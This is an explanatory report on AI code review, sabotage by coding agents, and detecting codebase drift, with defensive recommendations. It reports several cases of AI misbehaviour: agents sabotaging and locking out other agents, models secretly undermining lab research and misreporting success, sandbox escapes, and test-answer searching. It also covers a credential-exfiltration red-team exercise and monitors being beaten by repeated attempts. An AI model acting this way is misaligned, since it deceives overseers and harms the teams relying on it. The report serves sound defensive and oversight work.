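| Max | 8, across three models | A further reviewer checks and combines findings | 67% | 12 minutes | $7.90 |

GitHub tested Max on its own and Microsoft's internal reviews, and the other two on a much wider set, so the percentages may not be strictly comparable. At these prices, reviewing all 120 of the shop's pull requests would cost about $23 a day with Lite and $950 with Max. Anthropic's reviewer averages $15 to $25 per review, so the same work would cost at least $1,800 a day. The shop could run a cheap review on every pull request and an expensive one only on those in the higher risk tiers. GitHub's *Copilot code review* (2026) describes a setting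 that chooses the depth of each review automatically.

No tool has both high precision and high recall on AACR-Bench, a benchmark made up of human review comments and human-validated AI comments. *OpenCodeReview* (2026), published in August by the tool's makers, reports that Claude Code found 23–29% of the listed issues (recall) when it ran on Claude Opus 4.6 or Qwen3.7-Max, but only 7–8% of its comments were correct (precision). OpenCodeReview had a precision of 25–38% and a recall of 12–20%.

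### What developers do with the comments

Zhong, Noei and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review*, examined 278,790 review conversations in 300 open-source projects between 2022 and November 2025. Developers adopted 16.6% of the 88,011 code changes that AI reviewers suggested and 56.5% of the 25,673 that people suggested, or about 14,500 from each group. They also had to sort through the suggestions they didn't adopt, roughly 73,000 from AI and 11,000 from people.

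An AI reviewer's suggestion can be useful even if the developer doesn't adopt it. In a sample of 383 unadopted suggestions, 24.0% pointed to a problem that the developer fixed in a different way. Another 28.7% were incorrect, and 16.4% were unnecessary.

Adopted AI suggestions also added more code, lengthening the file by an average of 0.24 lines each, compared with 0.09 for human suggestions. The file's total cyclomatic complexity, which counts the separate paths through the code, rose by an average of 0.044 per AI suggestion and fell by 0.063 per human one. These effects are small, and some of the additions may be necessary; adding a missing permission check, for example, increases both the line count and the number of paths.

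Pull requests reviewed only by AI are also less likely to merge. Chowdhury, Banik and colleagues (2026), in *From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality*, found that projects merged 45.2% of 281 such pull requests, compared with 68.4% of 1,176 reviewed only by people. They blame noisy comments, because in 60.2% of the 98 rejected pull requests that only AI had reviewed, fewer than a third of the comments raised a serious issue. But they identified serious comments partly by keywords, and they didn't check whether the comments on merged pull requests were just as noisy. People may also prefer to review changes they already want, in which case low interest would explain both the missing human review and the rejection.

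False alarms can use up the time that an AI reviewer was meant to save. Copilot's Balanced tier posts just over one comment per pull request, and 75% of its comments point to real issues. At that rate, the shop would get about 30 wrong comments a day. If an engineer needs five minutes to dismiss each one, they would take up 2.5 of the team's 12 hours of review. Sending the comments straight to the coding agents would save that time, but an agent may act on a wrong comment and change correct code.

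AI comments can also change what people pay attention to. Zhong and colleagues found that 85–87% of the conversations started by an AI reviewer ended after its first comment. Some developers fixed the problem without replying, but a team that gets used to skipping wrong comments will probably skip some correct ones. Correct comments can also mislead reviewers. Yang and colleagues cite a controlled experiment in which AI reviews redirected expert developers' attention. The experts found more minor issues but no additional serious ones, and they saved no time. For a high-risk change, it may be better to read the code before looking at the AI's comments.

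*60 million Copilot code reviews and counting* says that GitHub aimed for thoroughness when it began building its reviewer in 2024, but later found that developers valued useful comments more. Anthropic's manual suggests limiting minor comments to five per review and posting only important comments after the first round. When Anthropic launched its reviewer, it reported that the share of its own pull requests with substantive review comments had risen from 16% to 54% since it began using the tool. The increase doesn't show how many more faults people fixed.

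### Why a second reviewer may miss the same fault

Suppose two reviewers each miss 20% of faults. Out of 1,000 faults, the first misses 200. If the second one's errors are independent, it also misses 20% of those 200, so 40 faults (4%) get past both. If it tends to miss the same faults, more get through:

| Share of the first reviewer's misses that the second also misses | Correlation | Faults that both miss |
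|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0 | 4% |
| 40% | 0.25 | 8% |
| 60% | 0.5 | 12% |
| 100% | 1 | 20% |

If two reviewers each miss a fraction m of the faults, and their misses have correlation r, the fraction that both miss is m² + r × m × (1 − m).

Reviewers can have correlated errors even if they never communicate, because some faults are harder to find than others. Suppose 80% of faults are easy and 20% are hard, and two reviewers working independently each miss 5% of the easy faults and 80% of the hard ones. Each reviewer misses 20% of all faults, and about 13% are missed by both, compared with 4% if their errors were uncorrelated.

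CRBugBench shows this pattern between people and models. Claude Opus 5 missed 20.4% of the bugs that human reviewers had caught and 35.8% of the bugs that people noticed only after the merge. By design, human reviewers had caught half of the bugs in the sample. If the errors were independent, a person and Opus 5 together would have missed 14% of the bugs, but they missed 17.9%. Adding a person still helps a lot, since Opus 5 alone missed 28.1%. People were better at catching maintainability problems, while the models were better at catching severe bugs.

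Repeated runs of one model overlap much more. Of the bugs that people caught before the merge, GPT-5.6 Sol found 65.6% in a single run and 70.4% when another agent combined the findings of five runs. If the runs missed bugs independently, all five would miss only 0.5% of them, but the combined review missed 29.6%. The combining agent may have discarded some correct findings, so the runs probably overlapped somewhat less than this suggests.

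Those tests compare reviewers with each other, but a team also needs to know whether a model overlooks faults in code it wrote. Zhong and colleagues found that in 94% of the 928 conversations in which an AI reviewed an agent's code, the same agent had written the code. The comments led directly to a code change in 30.9% of the 928, compared with 24.5% when AI reviewed human code, so these agents did find things to correct. But a fault that a model overlooks leaves no comment to count, so these numbers can't rule out self-preference, a model's tendency to favour its own output.

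The writer and reviewer can also share a mistaken specification. In the invoice case, the lead agent dropped the words "their own" from the request. A reviewer that compares the code with the shortened task will find that they match. In one CRBugBench task, from the browser-testing project Selenium, a code comment and the pull request description both stated the intended behavior. The code did something else, and every model approved it.

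### Making the errors less alike

The easiest option is to give the reviewer a fresh context, without the writer's conversation, so it doesn't inherit the reasoning that led to the mistake. The reviewer still has the same training as the writer and, usually, the same task description, but a second look by the same model still helps somewhat. In CR-Bench-v2, asking a model to criticise and revise its own review raised the share of defects found by 3 to 13 percentage points, depending on the model and the judge.

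Using a different model should remove some shared blind spots, but the evidence is mixed. GitHub's pair of models beat its best single-model setup by about five points, though with 219 pull requests, part of that gap could be chance. In tests by Yang and colleagues, one review each from Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol together found 66.8% of the bugs that people had caught before the merge, while three reviews from GPT-5.6 Sol alone found 68.0%. Asking GPT-5.6 Sol for a more comprehensive list raised its score to 71.3%, at $1.36 per review compared with $8.07 for five combined runs. A team should probably try a better prompt before paying for more reviewers.

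Neither remedy fixes a wrong specification. The reviewer needs the requester's own words to do that, and a good attribution record contains them. Anthropic recommends a separate review pass that compares the code with the written specification. At the shop, that pass would help only if it used Ines Ferro's original request instead of the lead agent's summary.

Executable tests replace a model's opinion of the code with the result of running it. A test for the shop could create two customers, log in as one and request the other's invoice. If the download succeeds, the feature is broken. Reviewing agents rarely run code, and those in CRBugBench did so in only about 8% of their steps. In one task, Opus 5 installed the necessary tools and built a small test project, which proved that a file was missing from the finished program.

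A test can contain the same mistake as the code. An agent working from the mistaken assumption that anyone may download an invoice will write a test that expects the download to succeed. For changes to money or personal data, the safest test is one based on the original request and written by a person or by an agent that hasn't seen the code.

### Testing a reviewer on past faults

The shop can build a small benchmark from its own history to test how well a reviewer works on its code, which public benchmarks can't measure. It collects past incidents, reverts and bug fixes. For each one, an engineer uses git blame to find the pull request that introduced the fault and restores the repository to that point, with all later history removed. The reviewer gets the pull request's original title and description, with no internet access and no hint that anything is wrong. Someone then checks whether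 its top five findings include the known fault.

Git blame often points to the wrong change. Yang and colleagues used it to trace 1,168 links, had an AI model check them, and kept 736. The shop should check each link by hand. It should also add some pull requests whose code has run for years without trouble, so that it can count false alarms too.

Fifty past faults are enough for a rough estimate of a reviewer's recall. If the reviewer finds 30 of them, its recall on similar faults is probably between 46% and 72%. A test of this size can distinguish a good reviewer from a poor one, but not a reviewer that finds 60% of faults from one that finds 65%.

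An AI reviewer's score depends on which faults the benchmark includes. *Evaluating code review agents with ReviewBench* (Hollon, 2026) describes a different benchmark of the same name, which the software company LangChain built from its trusted reviewers' comments. This benchmark tests whether an AI reviewer applies the company's standards, but it leaves out everything those reviewers missed. Opus 5 scored 15 points higher on bugs that people had caught in review than on bugs they noticed later, so a benchmark containing only bugs caught in review would probably overstate its ability.

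The shop should repeat the test whenever the model or its instructions change, because a newer model can find more bugs overall and still miss some that the old one caught. Between tests, the shop can track false alarms from developers' responses. GitHub (2026) added an option in August for developers to give a reason when they resolve a Copilot comment. Those responses don't cover bugs the reviewer missed, so the shop should add each bug that reaches customers to the next test.

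## Watching for deliberate sabotage

A benchmark of past faults measures how well a reviewer catches mistakes, but not how well it would catch sabotage. An agent that makes a mistake isn't trying to hide it, and will often make the same mistake elsewhere, so finding one helps a team find the rest. A saboteur chooses what to change, tries to make the change look ordinary, and can take the team's checks into account.

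Sabotage is also presumably rare, so reviewers get almost no practice at recognising it and nearly all their suspicions turn out to be wrong. The harm can be split across two changes, where the first adds something harmless that becomes dangerous only when the second uses it weeks later. If a different person reviews each change, both could read carefully and be right to approve the one they saw.

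### How often people notice security faults

People miss many security faults even when nobody has tried to disguise them. Braz, Fregnan and colleagues (2021), in *Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?*, asked 146 people to review about 140 lines of code that managed employees' holidays. Of these, 105 reported at least three years of professional programming. The reviewers didn't know the study was about security.

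Each reviewer got one of two versions. In the first, the program put text from the user straight into a database query, a fault that textbooks warn about. Of the 80 reviewers who got this version, 52 (65%) found the fault. In the second, the program accepted negative numbers, which gave users a benefit they shouldn't have had. Only 14 of 66 reviewers (21%) found this fault, although both come from not checking what the user enters.

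The researchers then told everyone that the code contained a vulnerability, without saying what kind, and let those who had missed it look again. Another 13 people found the database fault and seven found the one involving negative numbers. The remaining 60, or 41% of all the reviewers, never found the vulnerability in the code they reviewed. In eight of the explanations for missing the negative numbers, reviewers said they had mistaken an ordinary bug, which the researchers had also planted, for the vulnerability, which suggests that finding one problem can make people stop looking for another.

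A warning that comes before the review seems to help more. Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues (2022), in *Less is More*, gave 150 people a 160-line change that let users register on a website. It had two faults. After certain errors, the program wrote the user's email address and unencrypted password to a log, and it protected stored passwords with a method that experts consider broken. The instructions differed between four groups:

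| Instructions | People | Found the password in the log | Found the broken method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing about security | 33 | 3% | 21% |
| Look for security problems | 41 | 46% | 61% |
| The same, plus a general checklist of 22 items | 35 | 46% | 57% |
| The same, plus a checklist of 7 items chosen for this change | 41 | 46% | 68% |

Asking people to look for security problems raised the odds of finding one about eightfold. Neither checklist made a statistically significant difference beyond that, even though both had items that pointed to the two faults. With about 40 people in a group, the experiment could have missed a modest benefit. Still, a team with time for only one measure should start by asking reviewers to look for security problems.

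One reviewer who got no instruction said they had concentrated on "code structure/readability/architecture instead of security". Another had assumed that there would be "some separate security assessment". That assumption is easy to make in a company with many layers of checks, because each reviewer can believe that another layer covers security. The online shop already has two people read its riskiest changes, so it could make one of them responsible only for security.

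Reviewers would probably detect sabotage less often than this. They had a short, self-contained change with an easily visible fault that nobody had designed to escape them. An instruction that appears on every pull request may also lose its effect after a few weeks, which a single review can't show.

### How the xz backdoor came to light

In the best-known recent case of sabotage in shared code, someone put a backdoor, a hidden way to get unauthorised access, into xz, a compression tool that many Linux systems use. Freund (2024), the engineer who announced the discovery that March, explains in *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise* that the first signs were remote logins that used too much processor time and errors from a tool that checks how programs use memory. A failed login that normally took 0.3 seconds took 0.8 seconds with the new version of xz.

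Freund, who isn't a security researcher, first suspected the package made by Debian, the Linux distribution on the affected machines, but the problem was in the xz project itself. The next version of xz included changes that tried to work around the memory errors. The account that committed the code had been active for weeks and had discussed "fixes" for the errors on several mailing lists, so Freund thought its owner was probably involved. A team should therefore find out why a warning appears before accepting a change that makes it go away.

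Reading the repository wouldn't have revealed the whole backdoor, because part of it was only in the release files. Running the software exposed the backdoor's effects regardless of where its code came from. The shop can likewise record how long logins take in each release, how much memory and processor time the program uses, and which outside servers it contacts. If one of these changes without an explanation in a pull request, an engineer investigates.

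Investigating an unexplained slowdown is easier when releases are small. Many innocent changes slow a program down, so an engineer who finds a half-second delay after 30,000 merges has many possible causes to check. The investigation also takes time. When Freund found the backdoor in xz, the affected versions had reached mostly pre-release systems, which limited the harm. A company that releases every change to all its customers within minutes has almost no time to find a backdoor before it reaches them.

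### Why nearly all alarms are false

Engineers can't follow up every oddity by hand in a codebase that changes thousands of times a day, so a company will want software to flag suspicious changes. Because sabotage is rare, even a good detector produces mostly false alarms, as screening healthy people for a rare disease does.

Suppose a company merges 30,000 changes a day, about as many as Anthropic did at its peak in September 2026, and one in 100,000 is sabotage (nobody knows the true rate). That is 0.3 harmful changes a day, or about 110 a year. A detector that catches 80% of them raises a true alarm about once every four days. If it also flags 1% of the harmless changes, it raises 300 false alarms a day, and someone has to go through about 1,250 alarms to find one real case.

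The general formula is:

share of alarms that are real = p × d / (p × d + (1 − p) × f)

Here p is the share of changes that are harmful, d is the share of harmful changes the detector flags, and f is the share of harmless changes it flags. With the numbers above, 0.08% of flagged changes are harmful.

If each alarm takes ten minutes to investigate, the company needs 50 hours of work a day to investigate them all. Catching every act of sabotage would barely help, because one alarm in 1,000 would be real instead of one in 1,250. Reducing false alarms would help far more. For half the alarms to be real, the detector could flag only one harmless change in 125,000.

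A second check can get the number of alarms down. Suppose each check catches 80% of sabotage and flags 1% of harmless changes, and that their errors are independent:

| Arrangement | False alarms | Real cases caught | Alarms per real case | Harmful changes missed per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One check | 300 a day | One every 4.2 days | 1,250 | 22 |
| A second check on every alarm from the first | 3 a day | One every 5.2 days | 17 | 39 |
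| A third check on what remains | One every 33 days | One every 6.5 days | 1.2 | 53 |
| Two checks on every change, with an alarm if either objects | 597 a day | One every 3.5 days | 2,070 | 4 |

If a second check had to confirm every alarm, one person could handle the three that remain each day, but the company would miss 39 harmful changes a year instead of 22. If either check could raise an alarm, the company would miss fewer harmful changes but have more alarms to review. A company could require both checks to object for ordinary code, and only one for the few files that handle payments or permissions.

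Independence between the checks is hard to achieve. If the second check repeats half of the first one's false alarms, 150 remain each day instead of three. Anthropic warns that copies of one model tend to make the same bad decisions, so running the same model twice is likely to produce similar overlap. Giving the second check different evidence should help. If the first reads the code, the second can read the session log to check whether the agent's actions fit its task.

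The 80% figure is also hard to verify. A team can measure how often a detector catches known examples of sabotage, but a saboteur who knows about the detector will avoid writing code that resembles them.

With 120 changes a day at the shop, the detector would raise about one false alarm a day, which an engineer can easily look into. But at the assumed rate, the first real alarm would come after about a thousand days. By then the engineers would have dismissed more than a thousand false ones, and they might dismiss the real one too. To keep them alert, the shop could occasionally plant a harmful-looking change that its software always blocks from the main branch. This would also show how often the engineers catch planted changes.

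### A thousand agents and a proof that a computer can check

Sabotage is much easier to guard against when a computer can check exactly whether the work is right. In November 2026, Anthropic reported that 1,000 agents running an early version of Claude Fable 5.2 had proved Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean, a language for writing proofs that software can verify step by step.

The agents were repeating an earlier result. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem*, the first complete proof in Lean took 11 days and ran to 13 million lines, with 29,500 intermediate theorems. The new team took 28.7 hours and produced a proof one-seventh as long. In *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2*, Martin (2026) explains that the agents started with 60 statements to prove, a one-sentence outline of the proof and 47 smaller results from the earlier proof. One agent led and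 the other 999 helped, and no researcher directed them.

Anthropic isolated each agent in a sandbox on its own virtual machine with no internet access. Its only connection to the outside was a gateway that passed requests to the model, the shared Git repository and a database where the agents claimed tasks and left notes. A classifier checked every command and file edit before it ran. A separate monitor later reviewed all the team's actions. When agents submitted proofs to the main branch, a grader checked them there.

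Separate machines also had a practical purpose. Martin and colleagues had earlier tried running 100 agents on one machine, but more than half the runs had to stop or restart because the machine ran out of memory, disk space or processing power.

Lean's exact test removes most of the need to read the new proof, which would take one person more than 4,600 hours at 400 lines an hour. If an agent slipped in a false step, the proof would normally fail the test. People still need to make sure that the theorem's statement and definitions mean what they should, and that the proof doesn't assume anything extra. The earlier proof met that standard, using only Lean's three standard axioms and no unproved placeholders, according to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean*.

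The checker still has to be sound. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes a bug in Lean, since repaired, that let a false proof of Fermat's Last Theorem pass as checked. One reason to isolate agents even when their work has an exact test is that an agent that can't produce a valid proof might try to fool or alter the checker.

Most software has no such test, because nobody has written down exactly what it should do. For the invoice feature, someone would have to define who owns an invoice when two companies merge, when an employee leaves, or when a customer buys as a guest.

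Programs also act on the world, whereas proofs don't. An unnecessary function in the shop's code might send customer data somewhere it shouldn't go, while an unnecessary theorem in a Lean proof only makes the proof longer. Ordinary tests check that the program does what it should, but they rarely check that it does nothing else.

Some parts of a program can still have exact rules. The shop could require that total refunds never exceed what the customer paid, and prove that the refund code obeys that rule. The proof would cover only that rule, but it would hold whether the agent that wrote the code was careless or hostile.

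### Sabotage in tests and in real use

Agents can also work against each other without anyone wanting them to. Anthropic tested this in August 2026, prompted by behaviour it had seen in real use. In each run, three copies of one model had to rewrite the same program, each in a different programming language. At first, none knew about the others. The researchers ran this 120 times for each model, for up to four hours each time.

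Whichever model they ran, the agents soon assumed that someone was obstructing them on purpose, and they began to sabotage each other's work while protecting their own. They shut down programs, locked each other out and disguised some of what they did. With Mythos 5, 98% of runs ended in a truce, although agents running the Mythos models often locked the others out first. In most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, the conflict ended by force or was never settled.

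In many of the runs that ended in a truce, the agents removed their harmful code and asked for a person to step in. In several Mythos 5 runs, they instead held a contest to see whose version performed best, and the losers gave up what their users had asked for. That ended the fighting, but the agents settled a question their users should have decided.

No agent in this experiment started with a harmful goal. Three ordinary but contradictory requests and control over the same machine were enough to lead to sabotage. A company therefore has reason to guard against sabotage even if it doesn't believe its model is malicious. It can prevent this particular conflict by giving overlapping requests to one agent, as it would to avoid merge conflicts.

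Other tests come closer to sabotage of an employer. Anthropic found that some models secretly undermined an AI laboratory's research when they objected to the experiment. In one case, Gemini 3.1 Pro let the work appear successful and admitted what it had done only when asked directly. Several other models interfered without permission but disclosed it.

The evidence from real use mostly concerns agents that broke rules to finish or pass a task. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* reports that Claude models have escaped a sandbox to complete their work and searched a project's history for the answers to a coding test. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that in July 2026 about 700 OpenAI agents joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, apparently to learn how a test scored them. These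 agents acted without authorisation, and some caused serious harm. But there seems to be no well-documented public case of a coding agent hiding a fault in its own company's product to damage it. The xz backdoor was real sabotage, but Freund's account contains no evidence that an AI agent was involved.

This is only mildly reassuring, since successful sabotage may look like an honest mistake or go unnoticed. Random sampling can't settle the question either unless the sample is very large. If a company closely examined 3,000 randomly chosen changes and found no sabotage, the true rate could still be as high as one in 1,000 at 95% confidence. At 30,000 changes a day, that would mean 30 harmful ones daily. To rule out a rate above one in 100,000, people would have to examine about 300,000 changes and recognise every case of sabotage.

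### Comparing the defences

Since nobody can measure the risk of sabotage well, it makes sense to start with defences that work whatever an agent's motive, and then use detection to catch any sabotage they miss.

| Defence | What it prevents or reveals | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Limited permissions | Harm outside the agent's task | Harmful code within the task |
| Separate author and approver | A change that one agent or person pushes through alone | Faults that the approver doesn't notice |
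| Protected tests and build settings | Changes that weaken the checks | Harm that no check covers |
| Reproducible builds | A released program that doesn't match its source | Harm in the source itself |
| Monitors | Suspicious actions, even when the code looks fine | Actions that look ordinary, and alarms that people dismiss |
| Review of the accumulated change | Effects spread across several changes | Harm done before the review |

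Limiting each agent's permissions is probably the best place to start, because it doesn't require anyone to recognise sabotage. An agent that builds the invoice page doesn't need real customers' data, the password for releasing the product or access to other agents' machines.

Asking a person to approve each risky action is a poor substitute. Anthropic found that Claude Code users approved about 93% of permission requests and became less attentive as they saw more of them. After the company added a sandbox where the agent could work freely within set limits, requests fell by 84%.

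Fixed limits also work when the person giving instructions has been deceived. In a February 2026 exercise, a researcher tricked an employee into giving Claude Code a prompt that looked routine but asked it to send secret credentials to an outside server. Claude sent them in 24 of 25 attempts. There was little for a monitor to detect, because the instruction came from the agent's own user. Keeping the credentials out of the agent's reach, or blocking the connection, would have stopped every attempt.

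A company should build those limits from established software where it can. Anthropic found that widely used isolation tools held up, while a component it had written itself failed. Reviewers need isolation too. A flaw in Claude Code, which Anthropic has since fixed, allowed commands in a project's settings to run before the user had agreed to trust the project, so a developer could run an attacker's code just by opening a pull request to review it.

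Separating author and approver forces a saboteur to deceive or recruit someone else. With agents, assigning the two roles separately doesn't guarantee independence. If one lead agent assigns the work, instructs the reviewer and passes on its verdict, the lead controls both the change and its approval. The approver should get its instructions from somewhere the author can't influence, and use credentials the author can't reach. Signed commits can then show whose key was used to approve a change, but not whether the change is safe.

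The tests and build settings need the same protection, since an agent that can edit them can decide what counts as passing. Agents have to write tests for new features, so banning them from editing tests entirely would be impractical. The shop could let them propose new tests but require a person's approval to change or delete existing ones, or to change the files that control how the program is built, tested and released. Changes to the monitors' settings should also need approval.

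With reproducible builds, teams have two separately controlled machines build the program from the same source, then compare the results bit by bit. If the files differ, one machine may have added something. Teams first have to remove harmless differences, such as build timestamps. Both machines also need the right source. Two machines that both built xz from its release files could have produced identical programs with the same backdoor. Building from the repository would have left out the part of the backdoor that was only in the release files, and comparing those files with the repository would have shown a difference that needed explaining.

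Monitors can check commands before they run or report suspicious activity to people afterwards. The first kind can tolerate more false alarms, because a blocked agent can try another approach. If agents make 30,000 changes a day and each takes 50 commands, a 1% false-alarm rate would block 15,000 harmless commands a day. That would slow the agents down but needn't take up anyone's time.

An agent is more likely to get past a check if it tries repeatedly. Anthropic reports that Claude Code's automatic mode catches about 83% of "overeager" actions, in which an agent goes beyond what its user wanted. If each attempt independently had a 17% chance of getting through, there would be a 61% chance that at least one of five succeeded. The system should therefore pause the agent and alert a person after several blocked commands in one session. AI control researchers study such combinations of checks,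 assuming that the model doing the work may be trying to defeat them.

Reviewing a whole session later can reveal patterns that no single command shows, but it can't prevent the first harm. It also depends on good logs, which isolation can make harder to get. Companies that used Anthropic's Cowork product found that their security software couldn't monitor activity inside its virtual machine, although administrators could retrieve event logs afterwards.

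The most direct way to catch harm that several pull requests create together is to review their combined changes. Once a week, someone at the shop could compare the current payment and permission code with the previous week's version and review the differences as a single change. The reviewer would look for anything customers, staff or agents can do now that they couldn't do a week ago, and check whether anyone asked for it. The reviewer could also use the attribution records to sort the changes by agent and by requester.

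If those files account for 3% of the shop's 18,000 lines a day, a week's changes come to 2,700 lines. Reading them would take just under seven hours, more than a tenth of the team's 60 weekly review hours. The real figure should be lower, because a line that agents rewrote four times appears only once, but the shop still doesn't have time to read its whole codebase this way.

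## Detecting gradual drift

Software can measure most kinds of drift across the whole codebase, which the shop's engineers have no time to reread.

### How small increases get past a limit

Suppose the shop blocks any pull request that raises the codebase's total complexity by more than 1%. Agents then submit 200 changes that each add 0.3%. All of them pass, but the increases compound, so the code ends up about 82% more complex (1.003²⁰⁰ ≈ 1.82). The shop's forty agents can open that many pull requests in less than two days.

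A stricter limit wouldn't help much. To keep growth below 10% over 200 changes, the shop would have to allow only about 0.05% per change, which would block many ordinary features. The shop also needs to compare the code with a fixed older baseline, such as the version from the start of the quarter. A comparison with last week's code can still miss slow growth, since 1% a week comes to 68% in a year.

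Some growth is legitimate, because a shop with more features needs more code. A large difference from the baseline is therefore a reason to look closer. It also helps to use measures that don't rise just because the codebase gets bigger.

### Duplicated functions

The usual measure of duplication is the share of lines that repeat other lines in the codebase. Software can calculate this share quickly, but the measure misses functions that do the same job with different code.

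In *More Code, Less Reuse*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tried to measure this hidden duplication. They used a model that turns each function into a list of numbers, so that functions with similar purposes get similar lists. For each pull request, they compared every new function with all the existing ones and kept the highest similarity score, where 1 is the closest match. They left out functions that the pull request had only moved or renamed. Agents' pull requests averaged 0.287 and people's averaged 0.153. Lines added and complexity barely differed between the two groups, so a team that tracked only those would have missed the gap.

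The redundancy result comes from 617 pull requests in a single project, crewAI. The score depends on the closest match, so a pull request that adds many functions will tend to score higher than one that adds few, even if its functions are no more repetitive.

The researchers then used a program to classify the emotions in reviewers' comments on a wider set of 3,858 pull requests. Most comments were neutral. Comments on agents' work showed more joy and sadness than comments on people's work, and less anger, disgust, fear and surprise. Huang and colleagues suggest that plausible-looking code makes reviewers less vigilant. That may be right, but reviewers could also be calmer with an agent because there is no colleague to argue with. The program was also trained on general English and may misread technical discussion. GitHub's guide goes beyond the evidence when it says reviewers "feel better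 about approving" agents' code, because the researchers measured the tone of comments, not the decision to approve.

### Rising complexity

Total complexity grows with the codebase, so Orlanski, Roy and colleagues (2026), in *SlopCodeBench*, measure how much of it sits in functions that are already complicated. They call this share erosion:

mass of a function = cyclomatic complexity × √(lines of code)

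erosion = mass of functions with complexity above 10 / mass of all functions

Suppose the shop's invoice code has three functions. The first has 100 lines and a complexity of 20, the second has 25 lines and a complexity of 9, and the third has 16 lines and a complexity of 4. Their masses are 200, 45 and 16, so erosion is 200/261, or 77%. If an agent splits the largest function into three with complexities of 8, 7 and 7, erosion falls to zero, although the code still makes the same decisions.

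In the benchmark, 15 models each wrote programs from scratch and then extended their own code as new requirements arrived, over three to eight rounds. Erosion rose in 77% of the runs. Verbosity, the share of lines that are duplicated or match known wasteful patterns, rose in 75.5%. In one program by Claude Opus 4.7, the main function grew from 38 to 240 lines. Erosion averaged 0.68 in the agents' code, compared with 0.34 in 473 human-maintained Python projects. It rose over time in only 53% of those projects.

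This comparison probably makes agents look worse than they would in a company. Their instructions were only to solve the problem, and nobody reviewed their code between rounds. Newer models also do somewhat better on the leaderboard on Snorkel AI's *SlopCode Bench* page. At its highest effort setting, GPT-6 Astra has a verbosity of 0.16, below the human average of 0.19, though its erosion is still 0.56. The verbosity comparison is rough because the list of wasteful patterns has grown since the human measurements.

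Telling agents to write clean code lowered erosion at the start but usually didn't stop it from rising. With such a prompt, GPT-5.5's average erosion fell from 0.49 to 0.21, but the share of rounds in which it passed every test also fell, from 14.8% to 9.2%.

Feedback during the work had a much larger effect. Chapados, Gagné and Dziri (2026), in *Metrics-in-the-Loop*, gave four models a short report after each step, naming any function they had just changed whose complexity exceeded 6. On SlopCodeBench problems, erosion stayed at or below 0.022 throughout. Average erosion in a control group that got only general reminders was between 0.05 and 0.70, depending on the model. The researchers detected no effect on correctness but couldn't rule out a small loss.

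Much of the improvement came from splitting functions, as in the invoice example. When the researchers put single-use functions back where they were called, only 8–18% of the difference remained for three of the models. Those models' code did have 14–21% fewer branches in total, so the agents had simplified some of it. On existing projects, the effect was just a few thousandths. When agents received only feedback about untested lines, erosion rose for three of the four models. A team that gives agents one measure to improve should therefore track other measures that the agents can't see.

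### Broken dependency rules

Large programs usually have rules about which parts may use which others. At the shop, the invoice page may use the permission code, but the permission code mustn't depend on the invoice page, because a change to that page could then affect access everywhere. *ContextCov* (2026) gives an example from the code editor VS Code, where general-purpose functions belong in a base layer. An agent that needs a function for tidying file paths might put it next to the code that calls it, which works but breaks the rule.

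A team can measure drift by counting forbidden dependencies, and can write a test that fails whenever a change adds one. According to research cited in *Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?* (2026), teams rarely fix the violations that checking tools find, but they can catch and fix them before each release if the check runs in continuous integration. Ten such tools found an average of 77% of the dependencies in the code used to test them. They can also miss connections that aren't direct calls, such as two modules reading and writing the same database table.

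A tool can check code for drift from the intended design only if someone has written down the rules of that design. Otherwise, it can only look for general warning signs, such as groups of packages that depend on each other in a circle. *Mining Architectural Quality Under Agentic AI Adoption* (2026) looked for these circular dependencies in Java projects.

### Weakened tests

Teams often track coverage, the share of lines that run during the tests. But a test can run a line without checking its result, so coverage can stay at 90% while the tests become useless.

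Mutation testing measures whether tests detect faults. A tool makes a small fault in a copy of the program, for example by changing "greater than" to "less than", and runs the tests. If a test fails, it has caught the fault. The mutation score is the share of these faults that the tests catch. In the shop's refund code, the tool might remove the check that a refund doesn't exceed the original payment. If every test still passes, the tests would also miss an agent removing that check by accident.

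Tests written by agents don't seem to be generally worse than those written by people. In *Can Coding Agents Write and Transpile Unit Tests* (2026), Claude's tests caught 75% of planted faults on average, compared with 57% for people's tests and 55% for Codex's. *The Quality of Claude AI-authored Python Tests* (2026) also concludes that Claude's tests aren't weaker. In *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?* (2026), however, agents' tests caught 68.1% of 1,962 faults planted in the agents' own changes, while the benchmark's held-out tests caught 77.1%.

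These results describe tests at one moment. To check whether its tests are getting weaker, the shop can save a set of planted faults and run both today's tests and last quarter's against them. If last quarter's tests catch a fault that today's miss, someone has weakened the tests since then.

Mutation testing can't reveal that a check is missing. The faulty invoice feature never checks who is requesting an invoice, so the tool has no check to remove, and the tests could score 100% while customers download each other's invoices. Some planted faults also don't change what the program does, and an engineer has to recognise and discard them.

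### Departure from the specification

*Spec-Driven Development as Prescribed and as Practiced* (2026) describes two ways that code can stop matching its specification. An agent may depart from the specification while writing the code, or the code may change later while the specification stays the same. Some developers built their own checks for the second problem, but these were costly, and one worked only about half the time.

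Outdated documents mislead agents in particular, because agents tend to trust them. *Codified Context* (2026) describes a game project whose specification still named old data fields, so an agent connected the damage calculation to code that the team had already replaced. In experiments for *When Instruction Files Go Stale* (2026), agents fixed the assigned bug in nearly every run, even when their instructions were out of date. But they almost always ran an outdated test command that tested nothing and could still report success.

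A simple measure of drift is the number of specifications that haven't been updated since the code they describe last changed. The game project uses a script that warns agents about these specifications at the start of a session. Comparing dates doesn't show whether the text is still true, and an agent can clear the warning by changing a comma. It is safer to write a test for each of the most important requirements and count those without one.

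### Loss of human understanding

A codebase can pass all of these checks even if nobody knows how it works. Storey (2026), in *From Technical Debt to Cognitive and Intent Debt*, distinguishes this problem from technical debt, which is shortcuts in code that make later changes harder. Cognitive debt is the loss of a team's shared understanding of its system, and intent debt is the lack of a written record of goals, limits and reasons. People can repair cognitive debt by studying the code, but they may be unable to recover a reason that nobody wrote down.

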